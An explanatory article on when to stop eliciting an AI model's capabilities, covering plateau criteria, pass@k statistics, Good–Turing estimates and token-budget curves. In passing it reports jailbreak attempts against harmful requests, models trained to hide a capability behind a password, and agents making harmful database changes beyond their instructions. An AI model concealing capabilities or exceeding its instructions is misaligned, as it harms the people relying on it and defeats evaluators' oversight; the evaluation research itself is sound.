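# When to Stop Testing an AI Model's Capabilities: Plateau Evidence and Its Use in Treaty Evaluations

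## What is capability elicitation, and why is it hard to know when to stop?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers and government institutes run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They focus most on abilities that could cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computers or helping an amateur make a pathogen. The result usually affects which safeguards the developer uses. If the model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer can argue that ordinary precautions are enough, but otherwise it needs stronger ones.

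*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests for dangerous capabilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's power to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. This is abstract and hard to measure, and an end-to-end test would be unethical because it would mean letting an amateur build a weapon. Testers therefore choose tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and decide which score on those tasks represents the threshold. They use the results to conclude whether the model is above or below it.

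Take an invented test of skill at breaking into computers. A tester sets up 100 practice servers, plants one security flaw in each, and hides a secret word behind the flaw. The model receives a server's address and must report the word. Its score is the percentage of attempts that end with the right word, and the tester has settled on 50 as the mark of a dangerous level of skill. (All figures for this test are made up.)

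### What testers can vary

Capability elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task. A test score depends on both the model and what the tester gives it to work with. The techniques in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* range from better prompts to having several copies of a model criticise one another.

The easiest thing to change on the practice servers is the number of attempts. One complete attempt, from the first step to the last, is called a trajectory. A tester who allows ten trajectories per server can also count the servers that the model breaks into at least once, a measure called pass@10, or pass@k for k attempts. Another option is to let each attempt run longer. Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of a few letters each, and a token budget caps how many tokens one attempt may use. A bigger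 budget requires more inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model rather than train it.

The tester can also improve the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions and lets the model act, look at the result and act again. For example, a model needs a command line to probe a server rather than just describe how to do it. Fine-tuning goes further by giving the model more training, for instance on worked examples of break-ins. The AI Security Institute calls elicitation part science and part craft. All of these methods depend on skilled people spending hours reading failed attempts and working out what went wrong.

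These choices can matter as much as the choice of model. The institute cites research that found the gain from elicitation comparable to that from using five to twenty times as much training computation. Shah and colleagues cite security researchers who raised scores on a hacking benchmark by up to twentyfold by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. Reporting only that a model "scores 15" therefore leaves out information readers need to interpret the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that does not state the elicitation behind it "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

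### Why a failure weighs less than a success

If the model reports the right word for server 37 and nobody leaked the word, the test has shown that the model can break into server 37. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much.

If the model fails on server 38, it may lack the skill. But it may also have run out of tokens halfway through a sound plan, refused because its developer trained it not to attack computers, or needed a tool that the scaffold did not include. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare the usual practice of testing with small budgets and a single submission to judging a human expert under severe time pressure. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World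 Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point to more trivial obstacles, such as a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website or a limit on how often the agent may call a service. The tester knows only that this amount and kind of effort did not produce the word.

An evaluation score is a lower bound on what the model can do, but the finding that matters most for safety, that a capability is below the threshold, requires an upper bound. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that current practice easily produces evidence that a model can do something but rarely produces rigorous evidence that it cannot. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, reports that people have in numerous cases drawn previously latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

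Successes need careful interpretation too. Kapoor and colleagues note that benchmarks can overstate ability because test questions leak into training data and developers can optimise a model for any task that is precise enough to grade automatically. They add that when the chance of success is low, one success shows that the feat is feasible but gives little information about a typical attempt. The lower bound also applies only to the task as tested. A model that can break into a practice server with a planted flaw may not be able to break into a bank, and no amount of elicitation on the 100 servers will settle how far the skill carries over to other settings.

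Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that upper-bounds the performance a model might achieve in deployment. This accurately describes the purpose of elicitation, but each experiment only produces a score that the model did reach. To infer a score the model could not exceed, the tester needs an argument about everything they did not try.

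### The score as a curve

It helps to treat a model's score as a function of the tester's effort rather than as a single number. In this notation, *s*(*x*) is the score that a model reaches when the tester spends effort *x*, which may be measured in tokens, money, attempts or hours of expert work. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses the notation in a review of ways to measure capability. The graph of *s*(*x*) against one kind of effort is an elicitation curve.

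Suppose the tester makes ten attempts at each of the 100 practice servers, 1,000 in all, and tracks how many attempts have succeeded by the time each has used a given number of tokens. The score is 6 at 100,000 tokens, 15 at 1 million, 20.0 at 5 million, and 20.2 at 10 million, where the budget ends. The curve climbs and then seems to level off. A plateau is a stretch of an elicitation curve on which more effort adds less than a stated amount to the score.

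Everything in that definition turns on the stated amount, and McFadyen and colleagues supply one. They take the score at the cap and the score at half the cap, and divide the difference by the logarithm of 2:

*g* = [*s*(cap) − *s*(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The result, *g*, is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak when *g* is below 1. For the practice servers, *g* is 0.2 divided by 0.301, or about 0.7, so the curve has reached a plateau by their convention. The convention is descriptive, and they do not claim that a curve has stopped rising when *g* is below 1.

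The definition has other problems. Some curves never flatten within a tester's budget, and METR notes that the "score at practical plateau" is then not well defined. A model that knows it has 10 million tokens may also plan its work differently from one that expects 1 million, so a curve taken from long attempts may not match one built from separate tests with different token caps. A plateau is also specific to the set-up that produced it. McFadyen and colleagues ask readers to treat weak gains as a property of their protocol, which does not rule out larger gains with other scaffolds or tools.

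### A precise score is not a maximum score

People often confuse whether a tester has accurately measured a model's score under a given set-up with whether a better set-up would produce a higher score.

A measured score depends partly on chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. At the 1-million-token mark, the model had found the word in 150 of 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the standard formula for a proportion gives a 97% interval of roughly 12.5% to 17.5%, about 4.9 points wide. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that monitors the credible interval, the range that contains the true score with a stated probability given the data and the statistical assumptions. The software ends sampling once that range is narrower than the tester requires. Pilditch's trials of the method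 used a 97% interval and a required width of 5 points, which would let the tester stop at about 1,000 attempts in this example. A rule like this, which stops sampling when the score under one fixed set-up is accurate enough, is a precision rule.

Now suppose a colleague gives the scaffold a debugger, a program that lets the model step through other software as it runs. The score rises from 15 to 45 with the same 1-million-token budget. The earlier interval was correct, because the score without a debugger was about 15. Another 10,000 attempts without one would have narrowed the interval but not shown that the model could score 45. To decide whether to keep looking for improvements like the debugger, the tester needs a ceiling rule, one that stops elicitation when better elicitation is unlikely to raise the score further.

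The two rules draw on the same budget. Kapoor and colleagues point out that large samples are necessary only for estimating average performance. Finding the frontier means seeing what an agent can do at its best, with enough resources to work around incidental failures. They put the cost of one such experiment, in which Anthropic's agents built a C compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run), at about $20,000. Repeating it hundreds of times to get a more precise estimate would be too expensive.

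A ceiling rule still has to take some account of precision, because noise can look like a plateau. Between 5 and 10 million tokens, the practice-server score rose from 20.0 to 20.2, which is two extra successes in 1,000 attempts. With four extra successes, *g* would have been 1.3 and the result would no longer have counted as a plateau.

A tester who reports a ceiling also has to show that the search was adequate. One check is a positive control, in which the tester runs the same procedure on a model known to have the skill to see whether the procedure detects it. *The Elicitation Game* trained language models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then measured how well various elicitation techniques recovered it. If a procedure misses a skill known to be present, its failure to find a skill in another model is weak evidence that the skill is absent.

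### Why nobody can promise an upper bound

Shah and colleagues write that testers could always find a further way to raise a model's score on any task, so elicitation has no obvious stopping point. They define the goal of elicitation as finding the score the model would reach with as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. This is a sensible target, since the purpose is to estimate danger, but how much enhancement such an actor would carry out is also unknown. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ widely in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computation. Shah and colleagues think it would probably be too conservative, and a poor use of safety effort, for testers to put in more quality-weighted effort than any such actor would. They leave the right amount as an open question.

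The AI governance researcher Aaron Scher goes further and argues that nobody can put a firm upper bound on what today's models could do. His example is the claim that a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the computation used in a model's initial training, could get the best current models to automate 95% of today's AI research tasks. He thinks most people who worry about AI risk, even those who expect rapid progress, would call this false, but no one has a way to refute it. Refuting it would take a great deal of work on one model with many methods, and the work is never worth doing because developers replace their models within months. The tasks people care about also change every couple of years. Extra computation at run time is only a small part of what testers would have to try. They would also need to try scaffolds, fine-tuning, and methods that nobody has invented yet. One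 recent method, training models to reason at length before answering, reached the public only in late 2024. Scher thinks the last language models that anyone fully elicited were BERT, released in 2018, and its relatives, because thousands of researchers spent years on them.

One reply is that "automate 95% of research tasks" is too vague to be true or false, but that trends across successive models, together with a serious effort at elicitation, could make people fairly confident about a more precise version. That seems right, but that confidence would rest on a forecast, and Scher's complaint is that there is no test. His argument is also strongest against sweeping claims that allow enormous amounts of time and labour. A claim that a model scores below 50 on 100 servers, for an attacker with 10 million tokens per attempt and a month to prepare, is much narrower, and a tester could spend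 that month trying to disprove it. The result would hold only for that attacker and for methods that exist today.

### When more effort would not matter

The tester only needs to determine which side of the threshold the model is on, and that may be settled while the model's measured performance is still rising. If the tester had to reach the model's true maximum, the test would never end.

Stopping is easy when the score is above the threshold. Once the model with the debugger passes 50, the tester can stop, assuming the successes are genuine, because further elicitation can only raise the score. Stopping is hard only when the score is below the threshold, and then the decision depends on the distance to the threshold as well as the slope of the curve. A score of 20 that still gains 3 points with every tenfold increase in tokens has not reached a plateau, but it would need about ten more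 tenfold increases, or ten billion times as many tokens, to reach 50. A score of 48 with the same slope would pass 50 after one. A score of 48 with a slope of 0.7 has reached a plateau by the one-point convention, but a slightly better prompt might still change the finding.

A wide gap between a model's score and the threshold makes a finding more secure only against kinds of effort whose effect on the score the tester has some idea of. On the practice servers, a gap of thirty points looked ample while the tester was adding tokens, but adding a debugger closed most of it. Developers already leave a margin between the score that triggers action and the threshold. Shah and colleagues call this margin a safety buffer, but they justify it on the grounds that evaluations cannot run constantly and a model might cross the threshold between two of them. A buffer large enough to cover missed elicitation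 as well would have to be based on measurements of how much each kind of effort tends to raise scores.

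## What do more attempts reveal?

Repeated attempts at the same task, which testers score with pass@*k*, have the clearest mathematics of any kind of elicitation effort. Let *p* be the chance that the model succeeds in one attempt at a particular task, so that it fails with chance 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all *k* of them fail is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

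pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model breaks into a practice server on one attempt in ten, its chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts (pass@10) is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, and its pass@50 is above 99%. With enough attempts, the chance of success on a single task gets arbitrarily close to 100%, unless the success rate per attempt, *p*, is exactly zero. A lasting plateau between 0% and 100% can therefore appear only when a score combines many tasks.

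### Three sets of tasks with the same average

Most scores combine many tasks, and the average success rate per attempt does not determine how much such a score changes with more attempts. For example, a model might succeed in 10% of its attempts overall on each of three hypothetical sets of 100 tasks. A tester who makes one attempt per task would then report a score near 10 for all three.

| How *p* varies between tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
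|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: every task has *p* = 0.1 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| All-or-nothing: ten tasks always succeed, ninety never do | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Spread: *p* follows a Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution | 10% | 34% | 57% | 73% |

The Beta distribution is a standard family of curves for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. With the parameters 0.2 and 1.8 its average is 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.1. It puts most tasks very close to zero and scatters the remainder thinly over higher values. Averaging (1 − *p*)^*k* over this distribution gives the share of tasks that the model has still not solved after *k* attempts, which for *k* above ten or so is close to

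unsolved share ≈ 1.07 × *k*^(−0.2)

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Here, every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unsolved share by 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63, which reduces it by about 37%.

The hard tasks produce this behaviour. After *k* attempts, the model has probably solved any task whose *p* is well above 1/*k* and probably not those whose *p* is well below it. In the spread set, about 47% of tasks have a *p* below 1 in 100, 29% below 1 in 1,000, and 7% below 1 in a million. However many attempts the tester has made, some unsolved tasks would take only somewhat more. Each tenfold increase in attempts would add more than one percentage point until the tester had made roughly 100 million attempts per task, and by then the model would have solved about 97% of the tasks.

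The finding can therefore depend on the number of attempts. If the tester has set the danger mark at 50, the spread set is below it after ten attempts and crosses it on the 45th. A threshold is incomplete if it specifies a score but not a number of attempts.

### Where power laws come from in practice

The spread set is invented, but real models behave much like it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested models on maths and coding problems and found that the share solved at least once kept rising over four orders of magnitude in the number of attempts, often along a power law. According to figures in METR's review of capability measures, AlphaCode, an earlier system for competition programming, solved almost no problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

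These power laws seem odd at first, because the formula for a single task predicts that its failure rate will fall exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference using two sets of recorded attempts. In one, a family of small open models called Pythia attempted 128 competition maths problems. In the other, leading commercial models and Meta's Llama 3 8B were given 159 harmful requests, and an attempt succeeded if the prompt got past the model's refusals, which is called a jailbreak. The failure rate on each individual problem or request fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. For most of the models, the average failure rate across all the tasks followed a power law, because some tasks had such small success rates that they kept failing long after the others had succeeded.

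Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, for independent attempts, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* at large *k* if and only if the density of tasks near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). A Beta(α, β) distribution has that shape with *b* = α, which is why the exponent in the invented example is 0.2.

Llama 3 8B was an exception that fits the theory. Its jailbreak curve rose faster than any power law, like the curve for the equal set. The attackers succeeded on all 159 requests within their budget, so no near-impossible requests remained to slow the rise in the average.

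The shape of the curve at large *k* therefore depends almost entirely on tasks at which testers have seen no success. If a tester makes 100 attempts at each task, they will usually see no successes whether *p* is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, so they can't tell the two apart.

### Repeated runs on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original, research-grade maths problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains it. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI did 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the benchmark's three lower tiers. The share of problems solved at least once was 29% after one run, and 35%, 39%, 43%, 45% and 46% after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 runs.

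The gains shrink faster than under a power law, where each doubling of runs would solve a roughly constant fraction of the remaining problems. Going from one run to two solved 16 of the 205 remaining problems (8%), while going from 16 runs to 32 solved 4 of 160 (2.5%). Epoch AI extrapolated these shrinking gains to a cap below 50%, but acknowledged that an extremely slow rise with no cap would also fit the data.

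As a check, Epoch AI drew ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. That rules out a large stock of problems that GPT-5 could solve with a few more attempts, but it does not show that the ten were out of reach. Epoch AI would still count a problem as within reach if it needed ten correct steps in a row, with an even chance at each, so that *p* is 1 in 1,024. If all ten problems had been of this kind, all 1,000 extra attempts would still have failed about 38% of the time.

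Epoch AI then pooled all its runs of every model, and the share of problems solved at least once rose to 57%. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool that could search the web, solved 14 such problems. After adding generous guesses for how many more problems further runs of every model would solve, Epoch AI estimated that the models of October 2025 could solve at most 70%.

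Newer models have since passed that figure in ordinary testing. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Epoch AI measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87% on the same three tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest tier, though this is the developer's own figure. These scores show how soon a ceiling on existing models stops being informative about what AI can do, but they don't refute the 2025 estimate, which concerned the models of that month.

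The test itself also changed in June 2026, when a revision corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the lower three tiers (ten of the 300 are public) and removed 5 more, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of problems when it estimated the ceiling. A problem with a wrong answer key has a *p* of essentially zero for every model, so errors in the test may have caused part of the 2025 plateau. The size of that part is unclear because some errors may have been too minor to make a problem unsolvable.

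### A steady average and a growing reach

Government testers have encountered the difference between measuring a model's average performance and finding the most it can do. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by a network of AI institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. In the cybersecurity tests, two unnamed models, E and F, made ten attempts at each task in two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts, but the next five did not reduce it significantly.

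Results on individual tasks give a reason for caution about stopping at five attempts. On Intercode's 79 tasks, model E both succeeded and failed on 39 (49%) over its attempts, and model F on 45 (57%), so a single attempt could have gone either way on about half the tasks. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider pass@*k*.

The levelling off was a plateau in precision. The margin of error on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so doubling from five attempts to ten narrows it by only about 29%, and each later doubling removes 29% of an even smaller margin. This plateau would appear with any model, whether or not it had more tasks left to solve. After five rounds on the equal set (a round is one attempt at every task), the average success rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points at the 95% level, and the model has solved 41% of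 the tasks at least once. It will have solved 65% after ten rounds and 88% after twenty, while the average stays at 10%.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems when a tester used the web app and six on Epoch AI's own scaffold, but the two runs together solved eight different problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the organisation later ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4, and that in one of those runs the model solved a problem no model had solved before.

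### Estimating what the next round would add

A tester who cares about reach needs to know how many new tasks another round is likely to bring, and can get a good estimate from the rounds already completed. Suppose that after ten rounds, the model has broken into 8 of the 100 practice servers exactly once each. Dividing 8 by the 10 rounds gives 0.8, the expected number of new servers in the eleventh round.

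This works because deleting one of the ten rounds would remove from the solved list exactly those servers whose only success came in that round. Averaged over the ten possible deletions, the loss is 8/10 of a server, so a typical round added 0.8 servers to those solved in the other nine. The eleventh round should add about as much, or slightly less, because the easier servers have already been solved. After *n* rounds, the expected value of the estimate is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) over all tasks, while the true expected gain from the next round is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. The two nearly agree for hard tasks, and the small error is cautious because it overstates the gain.

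This is a version of the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Ecologists use it to judge whether a survey is nearly complete. If a naturalist has trapped 1,000 moths and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch, the chance that the next moth belongs to an unseen species is about 20 in 1,000. Software testers apply the same reasoning to fuzzing, which finds bugs by running software on many generated inputs. Marcel Böhme proposed treating each newly reached part of the code as a species, so that the number of parts reached by exactly one input indicates how much a longer campaign would find.

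The estimate distinguishes the three invented sets, which a single round cannot do. After ten rounds, the expected number of tasks with exactly one success is 39 in the equal set, 12 in the spread set and 0 in the all-or-nothing set. The estimated gains from the next round are therefore 3.9, 1.2 and 0 tasks, while the true expected gains are 3.5, 1.1 and 0.

The estimate is less useful for predicting many rounds ahead. Since the expected gain can only fall from round to round, ten more rounds on the practice servers should add no more than about 8 servers on average. The same reasoning gives a limit of 800 for a thousand more rounds, which is useless because there are only 100 servers. Ecologists use a related formula, due to the statistician Anne Chao, to estimate a minimum for the number of species still unseen. It squares the number seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice,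 with a small correction for the number of samples. On the spread set, the expected counts after ten rounds are 12 tasks solved once and 7 solved twice, and the formula gives at least 10 further solvable tasks. The true number is 66, since every task in that set has some chance of success. Tasks solved once or twice provide information about other tasks of similar difficulty, but almost none about tasks with a *p* of 1 in a million.

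### Forecasting many attempts from a few

A tester can estimate pass@*k* without assuming how *p* is distributed if *k* is no larger than the number of attempts already made. If the model broke into a server twice in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is the chance that five attempts picked at random from the ten include at least one of the two successes, which is 78%. For larger *k*, the tester has to extrapolate, which requires an assumption about how *p* is distributed.

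The usual method is to plot these estimates on logarithmic axes and extend the straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan et al., 2025) shows why this is unreliable. All the points come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are noisier than others. The power law may also hold only for large *k*, in which case the slope at small *k* will not continue. In the paper's tests, the method often predicted that models would solve more than 100% of the tasks.

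Kazdan and colleagues propose fitting the Beta distribution directly. The tester counts the successes on each task, finds the two parameters that make those counts most likely, and calculates pass@*k* from the fitted distribution. They also propose giving each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far. Learning whether the model solves an easy task 25% or 75% of the time does little to help predict performance at large *k*, whereas another attempt at an unsolved task might help a lot.

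They tested the method on recorded data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks, covering programming, maths and harmful requests. With a budget of about one to 100 attempts per task, they forecast pass@*k* for *k* up to 1,000 and compared the forecasts with the full record. Their method's forecasts were the most accurate across the models and datasets. A cruder fitting method from Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated pass@*k* at large *k*.

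The method is biased against finding a ceiling, though, because a Beta distribution never assigns a *p* of exactly zero, so every forecast eventually climbs towards 100%. The method can indicate that the climb will be slow, but not that some tasks are impossible for the model. A distribution that puts some tasks at exactly zero might fit the same counts equally well and predict a plateau. More attempts distinguish the two only slowly, because a task with a *p* of 1 in 100,000 will show no success in 10,000 attempts about nine times in ten. Kazdan and colleagues could not check success rates below 1 in 10,000, and they point out that developers with very large numbers of users need forecasts for a *k* several orders of magnitude beyond theirs. On this evidence, a forecast one or two orders of magnitude past the data looks defensible, but one that goes much further depends mostly on the choice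 of distribution.

The same arithmetic applies when the rare event is harmful behavior. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave office-administration tasks to nine models acting as agents and compared the database before and after each run to detect harmful changes outside the agent's instructions. Some models made such changes on some tasks, but no model did so on every run of any task. In the development data, which covered 13 harmful combinations of model and task, a single run missed the harm 80% of the time on average. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, one run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and ten runs would miss it 18% of the time. The study is a single-author preprint with few harmful cases, and a smaller confirmatory set gave a miss rate of 57.5%. Even at that rate, a single clean run would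 be poor evidence of safety.

### Where the assumptions fail

All of these methods treat attempts as independent draws with a fixed *p*, an assumption that fails when an agent learns from its failures. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that reflect on earlier tries, repair code after seeing an error message, or adapt a jailbreak in response to a refusal. Human attackers routinely do all of these things, so pass@*k* from independent attempts probably underestimates their chance of success. A model that works on one long attempt with a larger token budget may also do better than one that starts afresh each time.

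Attempts can also all fail for reasons unrelated to skill. If the scaffold lacks a tool the task requires, *p* is zero, and even a thousand attempts will produce a flat curve. Seah and colleagues used a language model to scan the records of their Intercode runs for such obstacles. It flagged failures of internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few of the easy ones. Agents may try to use the internet because they are already stuck, so the missing connection may not be what made those tasks hard. But if it was, ten attempts instead of five could not have helped.

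Pass@*k* gives credit for one success among many failures, which is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. This is easy with a break-in. For tasks without an automatic check, Brown and colleagues found that the common ways of choosing the best answer, such as taking a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Lucky guesses and grading errors can also raise the score, because each has more chances to occur as attempts accumulate. Epoch AI notes that its method is valid only because FrontierMath answers are almost impossible to guess. The Good–Turing estimate is particularly sensitive to false successes because it counts tasks solved exactly once, so a single false success on an otherwise unsolved task adds to the count.

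Many testers save money by moving on from a task once the model has solved it. Every solved task then has exactly one success, which makes the Good–Turing calculation meaningless. To avoid this, the tester has to give every task the same number of attempts or use a method, such as the Beta fit, that allows for unequal numbers. The estimate is also uncertain when counts are small. Chance could easily have turned the 8 servers with one success into 5 or 11, which would have changed the estimate of 0.8 new servers to 0.5 or 1.1.

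The right number of attempts depends on which attacker the tester is worried about. Someone probing thousands of poorly defended servers can easily keep trying, but someone attacking a single bank may get one or two attempts before the defenders notice. For the bank attacker, the average success rate is a better estimate of the threat than pass@1,000.

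## What does more inference compute reveal?

An attacker who gets only one try at a bank can still let that try run for a long time. To estimate how much this would help, the tester needs to plot an elicitation curve against tokens rather than attempts. A formula predicts the curve's shape for independent attempts, but none does for tokens. A model may find the flaw after 9 million tokens because it has ruled out everything else, or it may have been going in circles since the first 100,000. The tester has to run long attempts to find out.

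### Building the curve

Separate tests at 1 million, 2 million and 5 million tokens would be expensive, so testers usually let each attempt run up to one large cap and work out the results for smaller budgets afterwards. For each trajectory they record the final score and the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. McFadyen and colleagues define the curve as

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *s*ᵢ · [κᵢ ≤ *t*]

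Here *N* is the number of trajectories, *s*ᵢ is the final score of trajectory *i* (1 for a success and 0 for a failure on most tests), and κᵢ is the token count at which the model first reached that score. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at practice server 37 with a cap of 10 million tokens. It succeeds after 300,000, 2 million and 9 million tokens, and fails twice. The success rate curve stays at zero until 300,000 tokens, then rises to 20% there, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 9 million. Averaging over all 100 servers smooths the steps.

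A curve built this way can never fall, because a success still counts whatever the model does later. That suits a break-in test, where finding the secret word proves success, but it is lenient on tests where a model can revise its answer. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored attempts by the first or last answer instead of the best one, scores dropped on most of their benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

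### Why the axis is logarithmic

Testers usually plot tokens on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the budget by the same factor. Results plotted this way typically form a roughly straight line. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that each doubling of the token budget in its hacking tests raised the success rate by about the same amount.

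If a model gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in tokens, raising its budget from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds 3 points, but raising it from 9 million to 10 million adds less than half a point. The curve seems to level off when tokens are plotted on a linear axis, although the model is still gaining 10 points per tenfold increase. Plotting tokens on a logarithmic axis gives a straight line, so a real plateau shows up as a bend.

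The straight line can also mislead. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that steady progress on such a chart means each further percentage point takes exponentially more compute. At 10 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% takes a million times as many tokens. No score can pass 100%, so the full curve is S-shaped. It is flat at the top, where few tasks remain unsolved, and at the bottom, where the budget is too small for anything to work. A tester whose token cap falls on the lower flat part would see a plateau before scores had begun to climb.

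### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments. They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. The main experiment used five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), the 12 public FrontierMath problems, HealthBench, and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many academic subjects).

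Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the model was told whether each submitted answer was right, and in the other, only that its answer had been saved. Every attempt used the same simple scaffold, which replaced older material with a summary when the model's working memory filled up. The token caps were roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual benchmark defaults.

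| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Cap | Gain from usual budget to cap (points) | Same gain per tenfold increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

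The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets, a calculation that McFadyen and colleagues do not report. The gain on TerminalBench was only 1.3 points, but the cap was just 37% above the usual budget. At that pace, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. The gain on HealthBench was smaller, even though the cap was more than 600 times the usual budget.

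The two large gains are averages over very different models, and their margins are almost as wide as the gains. The figure for Humanity's Last Exam may also be slightly too high. McFadyen and colleagues describe its usual budget as 64,000 output tokens in one place and 64,000 total tokens in another, while their cap counts both what the model reads and what it writes. The mismatch is probably minor, because a model reads little before its first answer to an exam question.

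They added two hacking benchmarks from data that AISI had already collected. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must find a hidden string by exploiting a flaw. Ten models attempted them with a cap of 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Five models attempted it with a cap of 100 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues judged a curve to have flattened when their measure *g* fell below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. On HealthBench, the curves for all six models flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens.

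Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened early, while the later ones mostly kept rising. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models flattened before the cap when they received no feedback, while Opus 4.6 was still rising. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, which is consistent with its average slope of almost exactly 1 in the table.

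On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the oldest) and Claude Mythos Preview (the newest), had flattened. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 probably flattened because it got stuck, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the attack. The slope is near zero in both cases, so a tester also needs the height of the curve to tell them apart.

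### How many late successes a plateau allows

The one-point convention is stricter than it sounds because it translates into very few successes. One point per tenfold increase is 0.30 points per doubling, so a curve counts as flat only if the second half of the token budget adds less than 0.30 points. The calculation below applies that rule to the numbers of attempts in the experiment.

The 71 capture-the-flag tasks, at five attempts each, give 355 trajectories per model. A late success is one that comes after half the tokens have been used. One late success adds 0.28 points and the curve still counts as flat, but two add 0.56 points and it no longer does. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and 500 trajectories, the curve also counts as flat with at most one late success. On FrontierMath, with 12 tasks and 60 trajectories per condition, a single late success adds 1.7 points and makes *g* about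 5.5, so the curve counts as flat only if there are no late successes.

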